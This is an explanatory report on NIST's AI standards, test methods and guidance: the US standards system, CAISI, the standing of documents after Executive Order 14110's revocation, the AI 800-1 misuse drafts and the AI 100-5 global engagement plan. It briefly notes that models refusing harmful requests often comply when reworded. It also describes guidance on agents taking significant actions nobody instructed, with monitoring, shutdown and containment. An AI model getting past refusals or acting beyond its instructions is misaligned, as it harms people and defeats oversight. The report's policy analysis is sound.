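# NIST's AI standards, test methods and security guidance beyond the AI Risk Management Framework

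## What NIST is and how the United States makes technical standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff calibrate instruments, keep official time, sell reference materials (samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment) and support the state and local officials who inspect shop scales and fuel pumps.

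NIST does not regulate industry, so it cannot ban a product, fine a company or order a recall. It gives other federal agencies guidance on standards but does not control how they handle them, according to StandardsPortal, a reference site on the American standards system. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies would have a place to get an AI model checked, "and we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

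Two parts of NIST do most of its AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) studies how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, and its staff write guidance and sit on standards committees. Its best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from January 2023 that helps organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of AI systems they build or use. The other part is a center that tests advanced American and foreign models. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after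 a presidential order that September made "super intelligence" the official term for AI. The new term confused federal agencies (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate, which NIST sets out on the page NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, puts the weight on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A briefing by NIST (2026) listed three agreements with leading AI laboratories, which give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. Both ITL and CAISI use the abbreviation TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation: the activities that establish whether a system does what it should. (Verification checks a system against its specification. Validation checks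 that it suits the use somebody has in mind, which is a different thing, since the specification may have been wrong.)

### Standards, guidelines, test methods and evaluation reports

Most of what NIST publishes on AI is not a standard, although people often use that word for anything NIST publishes. The difference determines how far readers can rely on a document.

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that interested parties agree on through an open procedure. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a bank card from one country works in a cash machine in another because manufacturers and banks build to the same specifications. An organization that runs such a procedure is called a standards developing organization (SDO). Examples include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE.

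A guideline is advice that its publisher can write and revise alone. NIST usually invites public comments on a draft guideline, but the commenters don't vote on the text. NIST's password guidance, for example, recommends that organizations stop making people change their passwords on a schedule.

A test method is a procedure for making a measurement that somebody else could repeat. For example, NIST publishes a procedure for inspectors to check whether bags of flour hold the amount stated on their labels. It covers how many bags to pull from the lot, how to subtract the weight of the packaging, and how far a single bag may fall short.

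An evaluation report gives the results of testing one product at one time, like a crash-test rating for one model of car. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download, and NIST published the findings. Such a report sets no rules for anyone else's product, and it goes out of date along with the product it covers.

These categories overlap more than the examples suggest. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, has a definition of "standard" broad enough to take in terminology, test methods and sampling procedures. What makes a *consensus* standard is how people arrived at it. OMB (2016) lists five attributes of the process:

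- openness to interested parties, on a non-discriminatory basis;
- balance, with no single interest dominating the decisions;
- due process, including notice of meetings and time to study drafts;
- an appeals process for complaints about procedure;
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

So a NIST test method could become a consensus standard unchanged if an SDO took it through such a process and adopted it. Until then, it is NIST's own document, even if many companies use it.

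### Private leadership, with government at the table

Many countries have a national standards body that is part of the government or authorized by it. In the United States, the private sector leads, according to StandardsPortal. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, coordinates the system but has no power to direct it. ANSI grew out of a body founded by five engineering societies and three federal agencies. It accredits the procedures of standards development organizations (SDOs), approves their documents as American National Standards, and is the only US representative at ISO.

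Congress wrote this preference into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. Under section 12(d), federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of "government-unique" standards, which agencies develop for their own purposes. The requirement covers purchasing and regulation, and it does not apply where using a consensus standard would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical". Agencies must also participate in SDOs when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agencies' missions and budgets.

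OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in January 2016, sets out the details and gives agencies considerable discretion. It counts a standard as "impractical" if it would be inadequate or less useful than an alternative. Regulators keep their authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. An agency that prefers its own standard to an existing consensus standard must send OMB a written explanation through NIST. This reporting continues, and NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) came out in October 2025. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, which is common in a young field, the agency may write one or ask an SDO to start developing one.

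NIST's job under this policy is to coordinate. It chairs the interagency committee on standards policy and, by its own description, serves as federal coordinator for AI standards, tracking which committees matter and where the gaps are.

In May 2023 the Biden White House published the *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). It covers eight broad fields, including AI and machine learning, and calls for measures such as more research money and fewer barriers to companies' participation in standards work. The motive was partly rivalry, as the White House accused "strategic competitors" of tilting international standards work to their own advantage. It also said that American firms may stay away from standards committees because the technology is too immature to standardize, they fear for their trade secrets, they have more urgent uses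 for their engineers, or, if they are newcomers, they don't know the committee exists.

Nextgov's *First National Standards Strategy Aims to Keep U.S. Competitive in Emerging Tech* (2023) quotes an official's promise at the launch that the government would not "displace the private sector or dictate to them". Communications Daily's *Industry Welcomes Administration's New Standards Strategy, Doesn't Expect Major Change* (2023) reports that speakers at a trade-association webinar found the strategy helpful and expected no fundamental change in how standards develop. NIST no longer updates its fact sheet on the strategy, but ANSI's own national strategy, in an edition published on 6 January 2026, reaffirms private-sector leadership, according to NIST's *United States Standards Strategy Released* (2026).

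### How a voluntary document gains force

A voluntary document becomes hard for a company to ignore when somebody with power over the company relies on it. Regulators can incorporate a standard by reference, which means that the regulation names a document written by a private committee and everyone subject to the regulation must comply with it.

Purchasing is another route, and for NIST's documents probably the more important one. The Defense Department requires contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to apply a set of NIST security requirements and to pass that duty on to subcontractors who handle the same information. A small machine shop can therefore be bound by a NIST publication without ever dealing with NIST. Evaluations can also be part of purchasing. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing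 agency, to support the evaluation of AI models during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to them. Private buyers can include similar terms in their own contracts.

(Federal agencies are a partial exception to the rule that NIST compels nobody. Congress has made certain NIST information-security standards mandatory for the government's own systems once the Commerce Secretary approves them.)

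A published standard can serve as evidence in a negligence case, where the court must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. The standard helps to show what careful people in the trade do, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals decision, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Tug owners had no general custom of carrying radios, but the court still found against the owner because a whole trade can lag behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a company that follows a voluntary AI guideline has a decent argument in court but could still be found negligent.

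Some state laws give a legal defense to businesses that follow NIST's frameworks. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defense against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A 2025 Texas law on AI protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with NIST's profile of the AI RMF for generative AI or with another recognized framework. Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the terms of the defense by revising the profile, which it calls voluntary.

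### The dispute over private leadership

It matters who writes these texts because they can end up binding people. ANSI's *United States Standards Strategy FAQ* argues that the American system produces standards faster and fits them better to the market because the people who build a technology work with the people who rely on it, whereas government-controlled processes can turn political and stifle innovation. OMB adds that an agency that adopts an existing standard saves the cost of developing one and usually pays less for the goods it buys.

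Standards also matter for trade because World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A company whose design becomes the international standard can sell abroad without rebuilding or retesting its product. The White House's favorite example was mobile phones, where a proposal from Qualcomm, an American chip company, became the basis for all 3G standards in the 1990s.

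The trade argument seems the strongest of these because it rests on treaty obligations. The claim about speed is weaker. ANSI coordinates the system it is praising, gives no figures, and in the same FAQ lists keeping pace with technology among the system's biggest challenges.

Critics say this system transfers public power to whoever can afford to attend the meetings where standards are written. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that standard-setting is politics conducted in technical language. They say it produces winners and losers, and that the winners tend to be those who have early information and an effective way to influence the process. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legally binding standards online, objects that SDOs sell copies of texts that citizens must obey. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that its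 noncommercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use.

The best-known case of capture concerns electrical wiring. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, an SDO whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law, was to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a wall. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, where group leaders with walkie-talkies directed their votes. The proposal failed by 394 to 390. The plastic side appealed within the association and lost, because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. The leading steel firm was held liable only through an antitrust suit, which reached the Supreme Court as *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* in 1988.

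Defenders can fairly reply that stacking votes this way was an abuse, which the requirement of balance exists to prevent. But that requirement does less for groups that can't spare people for committee work, which is a more ordinary problem. ANSI maintains that anyone with a stake can take part, but it also advises companies that meaningful engagement often means "committing senior technical talent to standards committees". A large software company can do that for years, while a tenants' group worried about automated screening of rental applications almost certainly can't, and it may have to pay fees as well. OMB asks agencies, when they choose a standard, to consider whether fees and the ways of participating kept out small firms, public interest groups or the general public. The White House strategy also accepted that companies may have too little commercial reason to work on some standards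 with a large public benefit, and gave traffic signals as an example.

OMB says agencies should send qualified staff to the committees, where they can help achieve balance, but neither document proposes to put the government in charge. For AI, much of the committee work falls to NIST.

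## Which NIST documents on AI still stand

Anyone who wants to cite a NIST document on AI in a contract or court filing should first check that NIST finished it and hasn't replaced it. Titles don't help much in judging this. For instance, the latest version of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is a draft from January 2025, though the title reads like settled government guidance.

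### What the numbers mean

Each document has a prefix and a number, and readers need both. AI 800-1 and SP 800-218A come from different series, although both contain "800". (SP stands for Special Publication.) NIST sorts its AI series by type of document. These are the series a reader is most likely to meet:

- AI 100 is for reports, including the AI RMF, which is AI 100-1.
- AI 700 is for evaluation reports.
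- AI 800 is for documents from the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, on ways to assess the risks of advanced AI.
- SP 800 is for computer security and dates from 1990. It includes AI where security is the subject, as in Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft with the number SP 800-239.
- SP 2400 is a new series for AI, which appeared in autumn 2026.

NIST probably created the new series because of the change of vocabulary that autumn. In August it still used the old numbering, publishing *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as AI 200-2. The September order on "super intelligence" covers official documents, according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and in November NIST released two drafts under SP 2400 numbers. NIST's list of Special Publication series, last updated in March 2025, stops at SP 2300.

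Some new document numbers seem to be based on the old ones. The 2026 edition of AI 100-2, on attacks against AI systems, is SP 2400-102. But SP 2400-801 is a draft on measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task that comes from access to an AI system. It is not the successor to AI 800-1, although its number fits the pattern. Readers therefore need to compare subjects as well as numbers to tell whether one document replaces another.

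### Draft, final or replaced

NIST usually puts a document's stage in its number. The letters "ipd" mark an initial public draft, the first version NIST releases for comment, and "2pd" marks a second public draft. An "E" and a year mark an edition. A document without "pd" in its number is normally final.

The next place to look is NIST's online catalogue of security publications, which lists drafts and final documents separately and leaves withdrawn documents out of the final list. A document missing from the final list may still be a draft, or NIST may have withdrawn it. It may also fall outside the catalogue, which includes reports from the AI series only when they concern cybersecurity or privacy. For the complete AI series, NIST's *Publications* page refers readers to a separate site, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center.

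A NIST document may still be a draft after its comment deadline has passed. NIST finished its profile of the AI RMF for generative AI three months after releasing the draft, but it has left other drafts unfinished for years.

A final document may also be about to be replaced. In announcing Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the draft of SP 2400-102, NIST refers to the "historical" AI 100-2 series. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026. Until NIST finishes it, the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 remains the latest final text, and anyone who cites it should give the year.

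### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

Many of these documents began with Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave NIST a list of tasks, most with deadlines. NIST was to write generative AI companions to its AI RMF and its framework for secure software development. It was also to produce guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and to help make test environments available. Other tasks concerned synthetic content, international standards and differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person.

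NIST released four drafts in April 2024. Its main deadline fell 270 days after the order, on 26 July 2024, and that day it published three final documents, the first draft of AI 800-1 and a software package, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. ANSI's *New NIST Guidance Focuses on Global Engagement for AI Standards* (2024) describes the software as a tool for checking how well AI systems withstand attacks. The table shows how far each main deliverable got.

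| Document | Subject | Dates | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Managing the risks of generative AI | Draft April 2024, final July 2024 | Final |
| SP 800-218A | Secure software development for AI models | Draft April 2024, final July 2024 | Final |
| AI 100-5 | Global engagement on AI standards | Draft April 2024, final July 2024 | Final |
| AI 100-4 | Risks from synthetic content | Draft April 2024, final November 2024 | Final |
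| Dioptra | Software for testing AI models under attack | July 2024 | Released as open source |
| SP 800-226 | Evaluating claims of differential privacy | Draft December 2023, final March 2025 | Final |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful general-purpose models | Drafts July 2024 and January 2025 | Second draft, no final version announced |

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That ended its instructions to NIST, including those for unfinished work. The documents NIST had already published still stood, because they were NIST's own advice and their standing did not depend on the order. Three days later, in a second order, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Officials could therefore change NIST's documents, but they would have to do so one by one.

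Biden's order had asked for the differential privacy guide, and NIST still completed it about six weeks after the order was revoked. The order had also required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The revocation ended that requirement, but a different part of the Commerce Department, rather than NIST, had handled those reports.

### The guidance on misuse

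AI 800-1 is the only major item in the table that NIST left unfinished, and it was also the most ambitious. It covers the deliberate use of "dual-use foundation models" to do harm, but not accidents. The term comes from Biden's order and refers to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily become, very good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon.

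In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave developers seven objectives, with 20 practices beneath them:

1. *Identify potential misuse risk.* Before training a model, forecast its abilities from similar models already in use. Write threat profiles that set out who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that would lead to harm, and how much the model would help with each task. Then estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
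2. *Plan to manage misuse risk.* Match each worrying capability to protective measures, and decide in advance what to do if tests show that these are too weak.
3. *Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary).* Guard against thieves and disloyal employees, for example by requiring two people to act together. If the model is safe only while it stays secret, don't develop it until the risk of theft is under control.
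4. *Measure misuse risk.* Start with cheap automated tests, which may show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the result is unclear or worrying, move to costlier and more precise ones. Get the best performance out of the model that an attacker could, and give red teams at least as much information as an attacker would have.
5. *Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.* Collect evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. Estimate the risk that remains, consider a margin of safety, and change or delay the release if the risk is still too high.
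6. *Monitor and respond to misuse.* Look for misuse while protecting users' privacy, and plan the response. Promise not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith, and pay people who find flaws.
7. *Disclose misuse risk management practices.* Publish regular transparency reports and share verified cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

The institute acknowledged that little of this rested on mature science. Models that refuse a harmful request will often comply if somebody rewords it. An inexpensive benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may indicate a danger that disappears under more realistic testing. Developers may lack access to weapons experts, and some realistic tests would themselves be unethical or dangerous. These problems affect the fourth objective most, and the decisions under the fifth depend on the fourth.

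### What changed between the drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July 2024 draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In response, the institute added three appendices, on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also added advice for others who handle models, such as cloud providers, app stores and outside auditors.

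The institute also softened some of the central practices, which NIST's announcement doesn't mention. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft from July, advised each developer to define a level of risk it considered unacceptable, with a threshold for every threat profile. The January 2025 text instead has developers map capabilities to protective measures and consider their "organizational risk tolerances". The July draft told developers to "only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", and to modify, delay or cancel a release were the options if they found the risk too high. In the January text, the heading is about adopting "appropriate deployment strategies", and cancelling is no longer listed. The July draft also told developers to rely on outside red teams with real independence, which the January text reduces to one factor to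 consider when choosing a team.

These edits matter because thresholds make a developer easier to check. A company that followed the July draft would have had a written limit, and outsiders could have compared its later decisions with that limit if it shared the document. Under the January draft, it would have a list of safeguards and its own argument that they were adequate. That is still useful, but it gives outsiders less to check the company's decisions against.

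The software trade association SIIA had asked for some of this flexibility. It wanted the institute to admit the limits of current measurement and to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. The institute did not adopt the label, but it added a note that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the current state of the science. The Center for Data Innovation praised the effort in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and asked, among other things, for a way to report misuse after release and for more attention to systems in which several AI models interact.

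Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had more at stake than most. They can't recall a model after release or watch how people use it, so they can't meet much of the sixth objective. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

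NIST described the January draft as more proportionate toward open models. Its emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, probably helped open-model developers most. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a textbook or a model already online, the marginal risk of releasing another model is small, even if the subject is alarming. The July draft contained this idea, but the January draft made it part of the document's scope.

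The weakness of this approach is that the institute counted existing models among the tools an attacker already has, so each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of releases could each add little risk but add a lot together. The institute told developers to update their estimates as the wider situation changes, but that doesn't solve the problem because nobody in particular is responsible for the total. It also kept its warning that there are few ways to limit a model's spread once its weights are widely available, and suggested that developers first offer access through their own servers.

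Safety advocates were fairly content too. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) called the guidance structured and pragmatic, welcomed the advice for the wider supply chain, and noted that several changes matched its earlier requests. Since both an open-model coalition and a safety group found their requests in the text, outside opposition does not obviously explain why the draft failed to advance.

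### Whether the revocation mattered

The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. NIST kept the comment period open anyway, and left the deadline at 15 March when it updated the announcement in February. The Institute for Security and Technology still responded, with *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), dated 14 March, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security filed its comments a day later.

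The January 2025 draft is the last entry for AI 800-1 on NIST's list of CAISI announcements, which runs to late November 2026. The list includes later documents in the same series but no final version or withdrawal of AI 800-1, so the draft looks abandoned. People can still borrow from it, but they shouldn't cite it as NIST's settled advice.

Revoking Biden's order arguably changed little, because the guidance was always voluntary. No company had a duty to follow AI 800-1 before 20 January 2025, and the finished documents kept the same status afterwards. NIST didn't need the order to write such guidance. The institute also based its second draft of AI 800-1 on the National AI Initiative Act, a statute no president can revoke, and on a presidential memorandum of October 2024.

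But the order bound NIST, even though companies could choose whether to follow the resulting guidance. NIST could have written a guide to misuse without an order, but a presidential deadline affects which guides staff finish first. NIST delivered much of the work on exactly the 270th day, which suggests that the deadline put some pressure on the agency. The revocation removed that pressure.

NIST has kept working on frontier AI (the most advanced models) since losing the mandate. CAISI released AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing, for comment until 31 March 2026. That month it also published a report on monitoring AI systems in use. In November it released the uplift draft, with comments open until 22 February 2027. It has also continued to evaluate new models.

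In October 2026, NIST went well beyond measurement with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, written with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools to reach a goal. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, checking containment before resuming work, and notifying the government.

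That guidance doesn't replace AI 800-1, though, because it covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. AI 800-1 is about people who deliberately misuse a model. So work on frontier AI continued, but advice on when a developer should hold back a model that could help an attacker seems to have stalled. NIST's fullest advice on that decision is still the unfinished draft of AI 800-1 from January 2025. The revocation may not be the only cause, because the Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its mission less than five months later, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

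## Taking American proposals to international standards bodies

An American company or agency that wants an international AI standard has to persuade people in other countries to support it. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), numbered AI 100-5, gives NIST's advice on how to do this. Biden's executive order had requested the plan, which builds on one from 2019 in which NIST called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" by federal agencies. The 2024 plan is also meant for companies, universities and civil society groups, because the private sector leads American standards work.

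NIST organized the plan by aims, but in effect it sets out five steps: deciding whether a topic is ready for a standard, doing any missing research, bringing in the right people, choosing a standards body, and coordinating with other countries.

### Deciding whether a topic is ready

NIST grades topics on four questions:

1. Do experts and other interested parties agree on a well-defined need for an international consensus standard?
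2. Would worldwide involvement make the standard much faster, better, more relevant or more widely used?
3. Would it have much more effect if it came soon, for instance because other standards will build on it?
4. Does enough scientific work exist to support a sound standard, or could researchers get it to that point?

NIST answers these questions by judgment, without scores or weights, and acknowledges that the field needs more rigorous ways to assess readiness. The fourth question seems to matter most in sorting the topics, since NIST considers a standard useful for every topic on its list. A standard written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even incoherent. If it comes too late, the technology may have changed, or the leading companies may have already built everything around their own methods.

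| Grade | Topic | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology | A basic ISO/IEC standard exists but lacks newer terms |
| | Testing methods and metrics | Good research on general methods and bias, less on red-teaming |
| | Origins of digital content | Recording metadata may be mature enough, but watermarking and detection need study |
| | Risk management | The AI RMF and ISO/IEC standards exist, but setting risk tolerances needs work |
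| | Security and privacy | Research on attacks gives a foundation |
| | Information passed between developers and users | Model and data cards are well studied, but reports from users back to developers are not |
| | Training data practices | Standards committees have long worked on similar problems |
| | Incident response and recovery | Cybersecurity and OECD work offer a basis |
| Needed, but less mature | Resource consumption of models | Researchers lack settled ways to measure it |
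| | Conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard) | The underlying standards must come first |
| | Datasets for testing | People must first agree on what to test and how |
| Needed, but lacking foundations | Interpretability and explainability | Little evidence on which techniques help with what |
| | Arrangements for people and AI to work together | Metrics for performance, bias and trust need work |
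| | Hardware performance and resource use | Chips differ too much for easy comparison |

A topic qualifies for the top grade if just one part of it is ready, so the plan is not evidence that watermarking, for example, is ready for a standard.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still found the grades useful. She told Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, that people had called for American leadership on AI standards for years without making clear what they wanted to standardize.

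### One ready topic and one unready topic

Terminology passes the test fairly easily. Even "AI" has competing definitions, which NIST compared in a slide presentation, *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, allows for "explicit or implicit objectives". A system that learned a goal in training that nobody gave it fits the OECD definition better. Newer terms such as "red-teaming" and "model openness" are even less settled.

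Shared international definitions are needed because laws, contracts and other standards all use these terms, and a purely American vocabulary wouldn't help a company that sells the same product in Europe. The work is also urgent because other standards will reuse the definitions. Researchers, the OECD and a joint US–EU council had already done much of the thinking, so the next step was committee work. By June 2024, a committee had begun amending the ISO/IEC terminology standard. NIST still had that amendment on its list of contributions in March 2026, which suggests that work described as "ready" can still be slow.

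Explainability is a weaker candidate for a standard. A standard for explaining AI decisions could be useful in many countries, and there is a case for having it soon. But researchers have many techniques for producing explanations and too little evidence of how useful each one is, and for what. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, for example, and the bank explains that income counted most, the explanation might help the applicant contest the decision or help an auditor find a fault, or it might just sound reassuring.

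The missing research would have to compare people who receive different kinds of explanation with people who receive none, and measure whether those who receive explanations catch more errors or make better decisions. NIST also suggests considering whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits.

Standards committees began work on explainability without waiting for this research. By June 2024, one was drafting an ISO/IEC specification, and IEEE had two projects on the subject. NIST's grades can help Americans decide where to put their effort, but committees don't have to follow them.

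### Finding the people and the committee

Where research is missing, NIST recommends investing in it, preferably with foreign partners. In the meantime, committees can publish guidelines or technical reports, which take less time and require less agreement than a standard and may later become the basis for one.

Participants should include people other than engineers, because many AI standards concern how people and institutions use a system. NIST's suggestions include tutorials before meetings, handbooks, translations, staff time for committee work, and a "roadshow" at AI conferences, where many researchers know little about standards. It also wants more support for participants from low- and middle-income countries. SIIA (2024) proposed grants to send smaller companies to international meetings, though it recognized that NIST might need new funding or legal authority to pay for them.

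NIST prefers international standards bodies to regional ones and looks for an open process in which participants decide by consensus. Much of the work happens in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. American experts prepare the US position through a technical advisory group under ANSI, and each participating country has one vote.

IEEE is an alternative, with projects on subjects such as AI ethics and organizational governance. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, mainly covers the use of AI in telecommunications.

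A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally references one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to conform to the corresponding legal requirements. Americans sometimes have limited access to this committee, but it also adopts ISO/IEC standards, so a proposal that succeeds in SC 42 may later support European law.

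SC 42 also had few projects on measurement, which is NIST's specialty. In June 2024, only 3 of its 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement, and none dealt with measuring how AI systems in use affect society. By March 2026, according to NIST, the agency was contributing to projects on reliability, performance metrics and testing, and supplying the editor for a standard data format for AI incident reports. The testing work included two documents on red-teaming, a topic NIST had said in 2024 might need more research before it was standardized.

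NIST recommends working with other governments through joint standards projects, expert exchanges and shared principles in diplomatic statements. It also produces "crosswalks", which match the items in one framework to those in another, so that a company already following one can see what the other would add. But linking every pair of five national frameworks takes ten crosswalks, and revising any one framework can put four of them out of date. NIST considers international standards more efficient and durable, though slower to produce.

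### What business and civil society wanted

The draft of April 2024 drew 57 comments. On NIST's list of submitters, companies and trade associations clearly outnumber civil society groups.

ANSI (2024) praised the commitment to an open, consensus-driven process and offered to connect NIST with American standards developing organizations working on industry-specific standards. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, wanted industry to keep the lead and warned standards bodies not to get ahead of the science. It also wanted NIST to emphasize the American model more when dealing with governments that run standards work from the top down.

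The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a civil liberties group, called on NIST to involve civil society, academics and affected communities throughout the process, and pointed to the work of groups such as Data Privacy Brazil.

These positions overlap. ANSI's response covered ways to help poorer countries take part, and Business Roundtable endorsed both diverse participation and standards "sensitive to societal considerations". TechNet (2024), an association of technology executives, disagreed more sharply. It feared that social considerations would distract from consistent and unbiased evaluation methods, and it wanted standards based on scientific evidence, "not policy preferences".

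That separation is hard to maintain. Scientists can measure how often a face-recognition system misidentifies people of different ages, but deciding how large a difference is acceptable is a policy choice. A committee makes that choice whether it writes a limit into a standard or leaves one out. TechNet's point is stronger for the measurement method, which countries with different limits could share.

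NIST kept the social considerations in the July edition. It suggested international human rights agreements as a starting point for finding common ground, without requiring committees to apply them. It also kept the three grades, but at least three pieces of wording changed:

- The draft said that regulations "will" require some AI standards, and the final text says they "may".
- The final text bases good standards on practical experience as well as science. TechNet had argued from experience that standards must take account of market needs.
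- The middle grade now covers topics that need more scientific work "or maturity". This fits conformity assessment better, since its main obstacle is the lack of standards to check against.

M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, said the draft had too little on standards against abuse, fraud and cybercrime, but the July edition has no separate topic for them.

### The 2025 edition and the missing implementation plan

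NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 as AI 100-5e2025, with what it called "minor editorial updates". In the catalogue, the original abstract (Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues, 2024) opens with Biden's order and presents the plan as fulfilling it. The new abstract (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) leaves the order out and describes the public consultation instead. Elham Tabassi is no longer listed as an author. The keywords, including "diverse multistakeholder engagement", are the same.

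Removing a revoked order from an abstract is a reasonable update. But "minor" is NIST's description of the changes, so anyone who relies on a particular passage, such as the one on human rights, should check it in the 2025 edition.

The new abstract also omits the 2024 abstract's statement that an implementation plan would follow, setting out what agencies would do over the next 180 days. The plan itself said instead that a report on what agencies had done would go to the President within 180 days. Counting from publication on 26 July 2024, the report was due by 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order that called for it.

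Neither document seems to be public. NIST's March 2026 presentation covers the three grades and its committee work but mentions no implementation plan. NIST may have sent the President a report privately, but the public has no official account of which recommendations agencies carried out.

NIST has done some of the work in the plan. It has matched the AI RMF to several other frameworks, including Japan's AI guidelines for business. It coordinates federal agencies through a working group on AI standards and has run public webinars. NIST and the State Department were already cooperating on translations, standards training and professional exchanges when the plan came out. The plan's proposals for training people in partner countries have probably been set back the most, because they relied partly on USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration shut down in 2025.

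The plan also called for discussing standards in the AI Safety Institute's partnerships abroad. According to the World Privacy Forum (2025), experts from the United States, the EU, Britain and seven other countries held the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The Forum urged the new administration to keep taking part. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that drops "safety" and emphasizes testing, with Britain as coordinator. The network doesn't adopt standards, but countries that test models in similar ways should find it easier to agree on a standard later.

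### Cooperation and "dominance"

Official language about the purpose of this work changed in 2025. An order of 23 January made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). The order concerned AI in general, but in June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced CAISI, extended the aim to international AI standards. In a 2026 presentation, NIST spoke of making the United States "preeminent" in AI standards and combating the growing influence of adversaries.

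The approach differs from that of 2024, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The 2024 plan also sought American leadership and promoted the American way of making standards over government-directed systems. In 2026 NIST still used the same three grades, worked through SC 42 and described the government as one participant among many.

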